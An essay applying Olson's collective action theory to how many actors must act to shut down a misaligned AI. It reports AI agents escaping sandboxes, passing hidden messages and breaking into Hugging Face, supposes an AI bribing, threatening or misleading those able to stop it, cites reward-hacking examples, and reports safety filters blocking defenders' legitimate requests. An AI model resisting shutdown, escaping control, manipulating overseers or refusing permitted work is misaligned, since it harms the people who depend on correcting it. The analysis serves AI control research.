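# Is resisting a misaligned AI a large-group or a privileged-group problem?

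## Olson's privileged and latent groups

Collective action theory is the study of when people who share an interest will act on it together. Its best-known theorist, the American economist Mancur Olson, argued in the 1960s that a shared interest is often not enough, because each person can wait for somebody else to do the work. The same difficulty could arise with a misaligned AI, an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Suppose such a system is acting against human interests. Everyone would gain if somebody stopped it, but the burden would fall on whoever acted, so it is not obvious that anyone would. A company might have to switch off servers that its customers depend on, a government might have to start a quarrel with another state, and an official who gives the order on weak evidence might lose her job.

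In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe how a system could end up in this position. Developers train it with a reward function, a rule that scores its outputs, but they have found it very hard to write a rule that captures what they want. One system paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, and kept heading right after researchers moved the coin. People could simply switch these systems off. Shulman and Thornley expect that to get harder, because a powerful system that understands the wider world could learn that letting people turn it off is a poor way to achieve its goal.

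### Collective goods and free riding

A successful shutdown is a collective good because it benefits every member of a group, whether or not they helped bring it about. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, defined a collective good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. A good is collective only in relation to some group. A parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route, but a private good for those who have to buy a seat in the stands. If an AI threatens everybody, the group is humanity.

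Olson also distinguished goods that members use up from goods that they do not. When firms in an industry keep their price high by selling less, every extra seller takes sales from the rest, so each firm wants the group to be small. Safety from a dangerous AI is the second kind of good, because one person's safety takes nothing from another's. A group that wants such a good welcomes every helper and can usually tolerate some members who do nothing.

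That tolerance leaves room for free riding, enjoying a collective good while leaving others to provide it. *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the reasoning. If there is too little of the good, one person's contribution will not make up the difference, and if there is enough, that person gets it without contributing. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, since each knows that the project fails if he drops out, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the others.

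Olson argued that a sensible person will contribute for fear that others will give up if she does, but only where the others would notice. In a large organisation, losing one subscriber does not noticeably raise anyone else's bill, so nobody reacts. The hardest test of his argument was the state, which can draw on patriotism and ideology and supplies law and order that nearly everyone wants. Yet he observed that no major state in modern history had been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

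States get round the problem with taxes, an example of what Olson called a selective incentive, which is a reward only for those who contribute or a penalty only for those who don't. The incentive has to be worth more to a member than the share of the cost she would avoid by not contributing. It can also be a benefit, such as a service. Cooperatives associated with the Farmers Union, an American farm organisation, deducted its dues from the dividends they paid to farmers, so a farmer who wanted the cooperative's services also paid for the lobbying. With an AI shutdown, the equivalent might be a fine for a data centre that ignores an order to cut the power, or compensation for one that obeys. Someone has to be able to levy the fine or pay the compensation, and that usually requires an organisation that already exists.

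All of this assumes that people mostly look after themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives many exceptions, such as campaigners against the death penalty who have no personal stake in it and people willing to die for a cause. Olson conceded that his theory gave little insight into charities and religious bodies. Some people might well try to stop a dangerous AI even if doing so left them worse off. Olson's theory is most useful for working out what happens if nobody is willing to do that.

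### Three kinds of group

Olson sorted groups that want a collective good into three kinds. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it even if no one else contributes. Such a group needs no organisation, though its members may set one up to share the burden.

In an intermediate group, no member would provide the good alone, but the group is small enough that each member's contribution is noticeable. If one member stops contributing, the others notice the loss and may stop too. Foreseeing this may or may not persuade a member to keep contributing. Olson regarded the outcome as indeterminate and thought that such a group would get none of the good without at least tacit coordination.

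A latent group is so large that no single contribution is noticeable. Its members will not act without a selective incentive, however valuable the good. Olson called the group "latent" because it has a power to act that it does not use until someone supplies that incentive.

Size matters in this scheme for three reasons. In a larger group, each member tends to receive a smaller fraction of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to provide the good together, and organising everyone is harder. But size alone does not determine what kind of group it is, because some members may care about the good far more than others.

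### When one member will pay for everyone

Olson's test for a privileged group takes only a few lines of algebra. Let G be the gain to the whole group if it gets the good, and let F be the fraction of that gain which goes to one particular member. That member's own gain, V, is then

V = F × G.

Let C be the total cost of providing the good. A member who pays for it alone is left with V − C, and so comes out ahead if V is greater than C. Putting F × G in place of V and dividing both sides by G gives Olson's condition:

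F > C / G.

The member's fraction of the group's gain must be larger than the cost, C, divided by that gain. C is the whole cost, not just a fair share of it, because the test is whether the member would act even if nobody else contributed.

Suppose that stopping an AI is worth 1,000 units to the group and costs 50. C / G is 0.05, so the group is privileged if some member receives more than a twentieth of the gain.

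| Group | Member's fraction F | Member's gain V | Left after paying alone (V − C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equal members | 0.001 | 1 | −49 |
| 25 equal members | 0.04 | 40 | −10 |
| 1,000 members, one of whom receives a tenth of the gain | 0.1 for that member | 100 | +50 |

If 1,000 equal members split the burden, each would contribute 0.05 and gain 1, and the group would be 950 units better off. But a member who drops out saves her 0.05 and raises everyone else's share to only about 0.05005. Nobody will notice such a small increase, so the group is latent and the AI keeps running.

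Twenty-five equal members are in the intermediate position. None will pay 50 to gain 40, though any two of them would come out ahead by paying 25 each. (The political scientist Russell Hardin used the letter k for the size of the smallest subgroup that would gain by providing the good even if nobody else helped. Here k is 2.)

The last group again has 1,000 members, but it is privileged because one member gives up 50 to gain 100 and so has a reason to act whatever the others do. The other 999 free ride, gaining about 0.9 each and contributing nothing, but the shutdown still happens.

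Olson presented all this as a presumption, not a guarantee. If several members could each profit from acting alone, each might hold back, believing another will act. He doubted they would keep making that mistake forever, but a fast-moving AI might leave them little time to correct it.

A very large gain can also turn a large group into a privileged one. In the example with 1,000 equal members, each would be willing to pay the whole cost if the shutdown were worth more than 50,000 units. Olson thought such cases were rare, but he allowed that people working for a utopia might see the benefit as practically infinite, so that even a tiny share would be worth the effort. Escaping a catastrophe might be similar, since each person's share of the gain could be her own life. This changes little for most people, because no sum they could pay would stop the system. It matters in practice only for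 a holder, meaning a person or body able to stop an AI system or to take a necessary part in stopping it.

A national government could plausibly be a member with a large F. Using published estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the average US citizen's risk of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive today, justifies far more spending on prevention than governments now undertake. If they are right, V exceeds C for a single government on at least some measures. However, they acknowledge that the AI part of their estimate is the most speculative, and they are writing about prevention in advance. Ordering the shutdown of a system already in use may cost a government much more.

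### Unequal burdens, and too little of the good

Olson expected two problems even when a privileged group acts. He called one of them the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The member with the largest stake provides as much of the good as it wants, which is more than the smaller members would have provided for themselves, so they add nothing. The large member cannot do much by threatening to cut back, because it would suffer more than they would. Olson used "exploitation" to mean that sacrifices and benefits are out of proportion, and intended no moral judgement.

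The other problem is that the group still gets too little of the collective good. A member who receives a tenth of the gain will spend another dollar only if it brings the group at least ten dollars of benefit. This matters for preparing a shutdown, which can be done more or less thoroughly even if the shutdown itself looks all-or-nothing. If a better alarm or a faster way to cut the power would bring the group five times what it costs, this member will not buy it, and neither will anyone with a smaller share. Olson's remedy is for members to split each additional cost in the same proportions as the additional benefit, which they will seldom do without an agreement.

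The evidence that the largest members of a group bear a disproportionate share of the burden is mixed. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the argument to military alliances and supported it with data from NATO and the United Nations. The university lecture notes *International Alliances* give figures for 1964 that show the pattern: the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. But Portugal, the second-smallest economy of the fourteen countries listed, spent 7.7%, more than any other member except the United States. *International Security, Multiple Public Good Provisions, and The Exploitation Hypothesis* (2013) reports that countries departed markedly from the predictions after the Cold War, and proposes treating defence as several different goods instead of one.

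In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl (2007) tested the idea in a laboratory in Amsterdam. The 81 subjects played in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round every player received twenty tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. In ordinary groups each token in the pot earned every player half a token, so a selfish player would give nothing. In privileged groups one randomly chosen player earned one and a half instead, and so profited by giving everything. The privileged groups gave more than the ordinary groups, but much less than would have been best for the group.

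In some sessions players could also punish each other, paying one token to take three from another player. The privileged groups then lost their lead. The favoured players did not aim their punishments well, and the others responded weakly. The payoffs may explain this weak response. If only the favoured player gives everything, all three finish the round with 30 tokens. If all three do, the favoured player finishes with 90 and the other two still have 30 each, so they have little reason to feel they owe anything.

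The stakes were small, about 14 euros per person, and the level of the public good depended on the sum of contributions. Reuben and Riedl note that privileged groups should in theory do much better with a best-shot good, whose level depends on the largest single contribution.

### Two claims about stopping an AI

Having eight billion members does not by itself make humanity a latent group. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argues that politics, technology and culture help determine how many groups are privileged and how many latent. Humanity could be privileged if one company can cut the power, but latent if millions of people have to clean their own computers.

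One claim about AI, which builds on the privileged case, is that a few governments, companies or operators can shut a system down, so mass free riding is largely irrelevant because nobody else's help is needed. This is true only if they really have that capacity and a small number of them is enough. They must also judge at the time that V exceeds C, counting only their own gains and losses. If the shutdown takes several of them, they have to coordinate, and if any one of them could do it alone, they must not all wait for each other.

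The rival claim is that the holders are obvious targets because there are so few of them. Olson's condition takes V and C as given, but a misaligned AI might be able to change them. It could use selective incentives in reverse, rewarding a holder who does nothing or threatening one who acts, and it could mislead a holder about how much is at stake. Hume's neighbours, who wanted to drain a meadow, faced no opponent who could do this.

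The rival claim is true only if the AI can find the holders, reach them and sway them with the resources it has. The ones it sways must also be pivotal, meaning that their choice decides whether the shutdown succeeds. If any one of ten holders can stop the system, the AI has to win over all ten, but if all ten must agree to stop it, the AI needs to win over only one. Larger groups must also be harder to win over than small ones, since otherwise the holders would not be in danger because they are few.

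Both claims can be true, because a few holders might be quite willing to act if left alone and still be easy for an AI to divide.

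## How many actors a shutdown needs

Having only a few people able to shut down a misaligned AI can be a safeguard or a weakness, depending largely on how many of them have to act. The number of people who would benefit from a shutdown is a poor guide to how many have to act, because nearly all of them could not help bring one about.

### Hardin's k

Hardin distinguished n, the size of the whole group, from k, the size of the smallest subgroup that would gain by acting alone. According to Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of student notes on his 1982 book *Collective Action*, he classified groups by k. A group with a k of 1 is privileged, however large n is. If k is more than 1, the group is latent, and Olson's intermediate groups are those whose k is only slightly above 1. Hardin thought Olson had conflated two ways of classifying groups, by whether some member would act and by size, which often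 coincide but need not.

In the earlier example, a shutdown costs 50 units. If 1,000 people each gain 1 unit from it, k is 51, since 51 people could split the cost and each come out slightly ahead. If one of the 1,000 gains 100 units instead, k falls to 1, although n is the same.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, members of a subgroup of 51 can still free ride on each other, and they may also resent the people outside it who contribute nothing. They can do little about these outsiders because, like the largest member in Olson's groups, they would suffer themselves if they refused to contribute.

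### When a larger group does better

The sociologists Oliver and Marwell argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) that a larger group is often more likely to get its collective good, depending on how the cost changes as the group grows.

Olson's pessimism about large groups is correct when the cost of a shared good grows in step with the group. Oliver and Marwell imagine a university department whose members share computer terminals that cost $500 each. One more terminal improves everyone's access by a tenth in a department of 10, but by only a hundredth in a department of 100. A self-interested member would therefore buy one only if she valued full access at more than $5,000 in the small department, or more than $50,000 in the large one.

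A bridge is different because it costs the same however many people cross it, a property economists call jointness of supply. A larger group does not discourage someone who gains enough from a bridge to pay for it, and it is more likely to include such a person.

Oliver and Marwell show this with a university computer centre that wants to join BITNET, an early international network. One user has to pay the whole fee from her own funds, and only 1 user in 100 both wants the connection enough and has the money. Let p be the probability that a given user qualifies, here 0.01. The probability that she does not is 1 − p, and the probability that none of n users does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one user qualifies is therefore

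1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Users at the centre (n) | Expected number who qualify | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 100 | 1 | about 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The exception, which Oliver and Marwell call extreme but common, is a good that requires a larger contribution than anyone is able or willing to make. Then p is zero, so a group of any size has no chance of getting the good.

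A larger group may even need fewer contributors, because it has more people who would give much more than average. Suppose users want a $125 software package and are willing to give $5 each on average. If everyone would give exactly $5, it takes 25 contributors, whatever the size of the group. But if a few would give much more, Oliver and Marwell calculate that 15 contributors could be enough in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000.

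The economists Esteban and Ray reached a similar conclusion about competing groups in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*. They found that larger groups are more likely to win, even when the winners have to divide the prize, provided that each extra hour or dollar is sufficiently harder for a member to give than the one before. A large group can spread the effort so that nobody reaches the hours that are hardest to give. They also observed that "divide and conquer" would be strange advice if smaller groups were always stronger. However, they assume that all members of a group are identical, so their model leaves out the case that matters most for a shutdown, in which one member can do what the rest cannot.

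### Holders are not a random sample

Half of Oliver and Marwell's argument applies to resisting a misaligned AI. Cutting the power to a data centre is about as hard whether it saves one city or eight billion people. Someone who can cut the power and would gain from doing so has no reason to mind how many others gain too.

The other half is harder to apply here. The formula treats a group as a random draw from a larger population, so each extra person adds another 1-in-100 chance. But people get access to a data centre's power supply through particular jobs in particular organisations. If the world's population grew by a billion, the number of people in those jobs might not change.

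The formula becomes useful again if n counts only the holders and p is the chance that a given holder would think the shutdown worth its downsides. With ten holders and a p of 0.2, the chance that at least one is willing is 89%. That figure holds only if the holders decide independently. If all ten answer to the same chief executive, or rely on the same faulty monitoring system, they will tend to act or hold back together, and the chance could be as low as 20%, the same as with a single holder.

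Oliver and Marwell recognise that people are not randomly distributed, and they mostly treat this as an advantage for collective action. Very rich people tend to know each other, and the residents most threatened by a new expressway all live along its path, so it is easier for them to organise. Engineers who can shut down the same system probably know each other too, which helps if several of them have to act together. If any one of them could do it alone, it is more useful for them to think differently, because it is then more likely that at least one will act.

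### Sum, best shot and weakest link

How much one willing holder can achieve depends on how contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main possibilities in 1983, and *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) retells the story he used. Anarchia is a low-lying island where each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on his own land. If the weakest dike breaks, the sea floods the whole island. Safety on Anarchia is a weakest-link good, meaning its level depends on the smallest contribution.

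In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city wall to explain the alternatives. The city's safety may depend on the total effort of the builders. It may depend on the height of the wall at its lowest point, which is the weakest-link rule again. Or the city may have several walls of which only the highest matters, which makes its defence a best-shot good. Varian asked who would do the work under each rule when teams of programmers and administrators keep a computer system running.

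In his model, each person gains v if the system works and pays c for every unit of effort. The probability that the system works, P, rises with effort, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. If x is a person's own effort, her expected payoff is

P × v − c × x.

She keeps adding effort until the next unit would raise P too little to be worth c to her. A person with a higher ratio of v to c will add more effort.

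When efforts add up, the person with the highest ratio does all the work and everyone else free rides, because her effort already exceeds the level at which they would stop. Varian gets the same result for the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, any effort beyond that of the least willing person is wasted, so the person with the lowest ratio determines how reliable the system is.

The difference can be large. Suppose that P = 1 − e^(−x), where x is now the effort that counts under the rule. Someone who can set x herself stops where v × e^(−x) = c, which gives P = 1 − c/v. Take two administrators, one whose v is 100 times her c and one whose v is twice his. If efforts add up, she does everything and the system works 99% of the time. Under the weakest-link rule, she matches his effort and the system works at most 50% of the time. Adding a third administrator whose v is 1.25 times his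 c leaves reliability at 99% if efforts add up, but lowers the weakest-link maximum to 20%.

Varian concludes that when people's costs differ, adding people makes a system more reliable if efforts add up and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. This is because a larger team is more likely to include both someone very willing and someone very unwilling to contribute. If everyone were identical, adding people would make no difference under either rule, so in this model a larger team harms a weakest-link system only because its members tend to vary more.

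Even this may be too hopeful, because under the weakest-link rule it is also stable for everyone to do nothing. No one gains by building a high dike if the neighbour's is a foot tall. Varian assumes that people will settle on the highest level of effort they can all sustain, because everyone prefers it, but this needs to be tested in experiments.

### What people do in experiments

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had pairs of people play under all three rules, either taking turns or submitting sealed bids. Theory predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The results strongly confirmed this when players took turns. With sealed bids, players moved only part of the way towards the theoretical ideal.

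With two players under the weakest-link rule, a player who gives less reduces the good for herself, and the first player can expect the second to match her contribution. Under the best-shot rule, the first player can give nothing and leave the second to provide the good.

Larger groups do worse in weakest-link games. Cartwright and colleagues describe a standard version in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. If everyone picks 7, each earns 1.3. If one player picks 1, that player earns 0.7 and anyone who picked 7 earns only 0.1. In earlier experiments, groups of two or three usually kept cooperating, but in groups of four or more, choices tended to fall quickly towards the minimum. Cartwright and colleagues let one member of a group of four choose first, in public. Some groups then did well, but most still did badly, and leaders who volunteered did no better than leaders chosen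 at random.

*Excludability* (Croson, Fatas and colleagues, 2015) compared all three rules in teams of four. The subjects, 272 economics students in Valencia, played twenty rounds with the same teammates. In each round, each student split an allowance between herself and a team project. Every member also received twice the project's output, which was the average, lowest or highest contribution, depending on the session. The 24 teams that played these basic versions got the following results.

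| Output depends on | Average contribution | Output, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 31% | 31% |
| Lowest contribution (weakest link) | 22% | 13% |
| Highest contribution (best shot) | 35% | 79% |

The weakest-link teams contributed least, which is hard to reconcile with the order that Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed in pairs. Ordinary free riding does not explain this, because a player who gave less than her teammates lost two cents of output for every cent she saved. According to Cartwright and colleagues, the common explanation is a lack of trust, since one low contribution wastes everyone else's high ones.

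The best-shot teams did well although many players gave little. One full contribution was enough to reach the maximum, so an average contribution of 25% would have been ideal. The teams gave somewhat more than that on average but missed the maximum in some rounds because nobody gave everything.

Croson and colleagues also tested a selective incentive by excluding the lowest contributor from the benefits. Output rose to 88% when it depended on the average contribution and to 100% under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule it rose only to 26%, which was not a statistically significant change. Excluding a member did not undo the damage from their low contribution. When the other members shared what the excluded member lost, output reached 61%.

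The players were students, playing anonymously for about 16 euros each. People trying to stop a dangerous AI would have more at stake and could presumably talk to each other, which has reduced failures in some experiments. Communication may help less in larger groups. Cartwright and colleagues mention one experiment in which a leader read out a statement urging the players to coordinate, which worked in pairs but not in groups of ten.

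### Holders, and how many of them must act

A shutdown usually either works or does not, so the important quantity is r, the number of holders, out of m in total, who must act for it to work. If any one of them is enough, r = 1 and the shutdown is a best-shot good. If all of them are needed, r = m and it is a weakest-link good. Many arrangements fall in between, such as one in which any five of ten holders can stop the system.

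Suppose each of the m holders acts independently with probability p. The shutdown succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m if one holder is enough (r = 1), and with probability p^m if all of them must act (r = m). For ten holders, the results are as follows.

| Holders who must act, out of ten | Success if each is 90% likely to act | Success if each is 50% likely to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
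| 5 | over 99.9% | 62% |
| 9 | 74% | 1% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% |

If any one of ten holders can stop the AI, and each independently has a 50% chance of acting, they are almost certain to stop it. If all ten must act, they will fail about two times in three, even if each is 90% reliable. Adding an eleventh holder makes a shutdown more likely when one is enough and less likely when all must act.

Hardin's k cannot be smaller than r, because no subgroup can provide the good without the people whose action is necessary, but k can be larger. Suppose a single holder would gain 40 from a shutdown but bear a cost of 50. She could act alone, but she will not. If another member of the group also gains 40 and pays her 20 towards the cost, she ends up 10 ahead and he ends up 20 ahead. Here r is 1 and k is 2. Olson's condition for a privileged group, that some member's gain exceeds the whole cost, therefore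 has to hold for somebody who can carry out the shutdown or get others to do it.

### Three tasks for one population

"Stopping a misaligned AI" covers several tasks, and the same population may be privileged for one of them but not for the others.

A system that runs only on known servers is the easiest to stop. An operator who can cut the power to all of them can do it alone, and perhaps so can the company that owns them or a government that can give the company orders. So r is often 1, and humanity is then a privileged group if V exceeds C for any one of these actors. They might still all wait for each other, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. But r is higher if the servers are divided between companies. If three companies each run part of the system and any part can keep it going, all three have to act, even if several engineers at each company could cut the power to its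 servers.

Removing copies from many machines is much harder. Suppose the system has spread to a million computers with different owners, each of whom can clean only her own. If one surviving copy can spread again, every owner must act, so r = m, or one million. If the AI needs a large number of machines to do serious harm, cleaning most of them may be enough, and r will be somewhat lower. The total work is also less like the cost of a bridge, because a world with more people would probably have more computers to clean. The work would therefore grow with the group, as it did with the shared terminals.

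When r = m, every owner is needed, so in theory nobody can free ride. But an owner's effort changes the outcome only if all the others do their part. Even if each of them were 99.99% certain to do it, the chance that all 999,999 would do it is practically zero, so each owner has little reason to act. For this task humanity is a latent group, and the owners would need a selective incentive.

The case is different when every capable developer must hold back. Suppose five companies can build a dangerous system, and people are safe only if all five hold back. Then r = m = 5. The companies are few enough to watch each other, so they form an intermediate group. They cannot be a privileged group unless someone can make all five comply, because no company can provide safety by holding back alone, however much it would gain from safety.

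In a group of five, a company that thinks each of the others is 90% likely to hold back has a 66% chance of being pivotal. That chance falls to 39% with ten companies and about 14% with twenty. Each additional company also makes it more likely that at least one has little to gain from restraint or a lot to lose by it, which is Varian's point about variety. The experiment by Croson and colleagues suggests that excluding a company that fails to hold back would do little by itself, because the dangerous system would already exist.

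| Task | Holders (m) | Who must act (r) | Kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a system on known servers | A few | Often 1 | Privileged, if V exceeds C for one holder |
| Removing copies from a million machines | 1,000,000 | Close to 1,000,000 | Latent |
| Restraint by five capable developers | 5 | 5 | Intermediate |

Tasks in which r is close to m are even harder against an opponent, who can choose which link to attack. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, studied this in an experiment where the attacker won by taking any one of several targets. In one version, the side that committed more forces to a target was sure to win it, and attackers put everything into a single random target more than 80% of the time. In the other, committing more forces only improved the odds. Attackers should then have spread their forces equally,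 but almost 45% of the time they still attacked only one target.

*The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyses a contest in which both the attackers and the defenders are groups. The defenders are only as strong as their weakest member, while the attackers are as strong as their strongest. When everyone on a side has the same stake, the model's most stable outcome has one active attacker, and the other attackers free ride. Removing an AI's copies looks similar if every owner has to succeed and only one copy has to survive.

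Varian's own model of an attacker gives a less pessimistic result, though it has only one person on each side. If effort is less of a burden for the defender than for the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do only enough to keep him away. If it is less of a burden for the attacker, the defender has to make as much effort as he can.

Neither m nor r is fixed. If a software company could push an update to all million machines, r for removing the copies would go back to 1, at least until the AI found a way to block the update. Similarly, a government could reduce r for restraint from 5 to 1 if it had jurisdiction over all five developers. If three developers were in one country and two in another, both governments would have to act, so r would fall only to 2.

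## Stopping a system that runs on known servers

One privileged actor may be enough to stop a misaligned AI that runs only on known servers, but that actor has to notice that something is wrong, know which machines to stop, and usually have the legal authority to stop them. In June 2026, the US government made one developer withdraw a model the developer wanted to keep in use. In July, another developer discovered that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had been escaping its controls for about two months.

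### What each holder can switch off

The developer has the most precise control. It can withdraw one model and leave the rest running, or stop a single test. It can also lock away the model's weights, the files of numbers needed to run it again. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, withdrew two of them within about five hours of a government order. Withdrawing a model mainly harms its customers. A developer that controls every running copy can stop the model without anyone's help.

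The cloud company that rents out the servers could close an account or switch off the machines behind it, probably within minutes once it knew which ones, even if the developer objected or had lost control of its own systems. But it may not know what each of a customer's programs is doing, so it might have to stop harmless services along with the dangerous one. Some products allow a narrower shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes an "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the passwords and keys the agent needs. MuleSoft claims this works even if the agent tries to evade it.

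A single cloud company cannot stop a model that also runs elsewhere. Anthropic offered Fable 5, one of the two models it withdrew, on its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of those three had dropped the model, customers could have gone to another, whereas Anthropic could remove it from all of them.

The operator of a data centre can cut the power without understanding the software. This works at once but also shuts down everything else in the building. An electricity company is in a weaker position, because large data centres usually have backup generators and cutting off a whole district would also hit homes and hospitals. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, ranks possible responses to a hostile AI from least to most severe, starting with isolating particular systems, then closing networks and denying the AI computing power, and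 finally shutting down the power supply. The last is only for cases where the alternative is a threat to humanity's existence, since losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people.

A network operator can disconnect a data centre, which also cuts off every other service there. The AI keeps running but cannot reach anything outside if the operator has closed every route. Gruetzemacher calls this containment and warns that it only gives people time to deal with the AI. The danger returns if the operator reconnects the data centre before they have done so.

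A national government can rarely shut down an AI system itself. It can order anyone on its territory who is able to shut the system down to do so, but it relies on others to carry out the order and has little power over servers abroad. Its legal powers may also be poorly suited to the task. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) found that no American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system already in operation, so officials have to use powers designed for other purposes.

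The number of holders also depends on how concentrated the computing is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) identifies computing power as the main point at which governments could intervene. It says that only dozens of factories make the most advanced chips. But closing a factory would not stop chips already running, and the paper cites forecasts that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow a hundredfold by 2030.

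To stop chips already in use, a government has to know where they are. Barnett and colleagues saw no technical obstacle to tracking shipments, inspecting data centres or restricting what runs in them, though moving AI computing into a small number of registered data centres would take significant effort. They thought there were not even working prototypes of controls built into the chips. Axios, however, reports that versions of such chips exist. These would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Either way, a government that wants to stop a system today has to rely on the people who run the servers.

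### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable shared an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Mythos only to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable had additional safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that blocked dangerous requests.

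On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, and that officials spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Fable was still available when the deadline passed.

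Anthropic received the written legal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the phone call and less than five hours after the order arrived.

The order barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes it as an "is-informed letter", a notice that a particular company needs a licence for certain exports. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, as *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) points out, people defending the computer networks of partner countries. The order did not require Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check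 nationality in real time, so it suspended both for all users. Its other models stayed available.

Restoring access took much longer. On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, nearly three weeks after its withdrawal. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported, but also flags more harmless requests. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to do so.

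Anthropic and the government still disagreed about whether the shutdown was justified. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and argued that a narrow weakness was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

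Mass free riding made no difference to the outcome, because none of Fable's users had to do anything for it to be withdrawn, and they could not have kept it available if they had tried. But the withdrawal did depend on both Anthropic and the government. Anthropic could have withdrawn the model alone at any time but did not want to. The government wanted it withdrawn but needed Anthropic to do it, and its requests achieved nothing until it sent a legally binding order.

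This was an easy test, because the company obeyed and the model did not resist. Officials were worried about what people might do with the model, and nobody had accused it of pursuing its own goals. Anthropic must also have kept the weights, because it could put the model back into service. The case therefore shows that a government and a developer can quickly withdraw a product from customers, but not that they could do the same to a system that was working against them.

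### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, and most of them should have had no contact with the internet or each other. But they could download software through an internal service called Artifactory, and they learned to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

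OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in Artifactory |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through Artifactory |
| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents puts Artifactory out of service |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt Artifactory, deleting the messages; agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
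| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face noticed the attack because it used a language model to sort through security signals. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the attack at 17,600 actions over four and a half days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys to its systems, none of which required knowing whose agents these were.

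When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. A holder that relies on somebody else's AI in an emergency may have its requests blocked.

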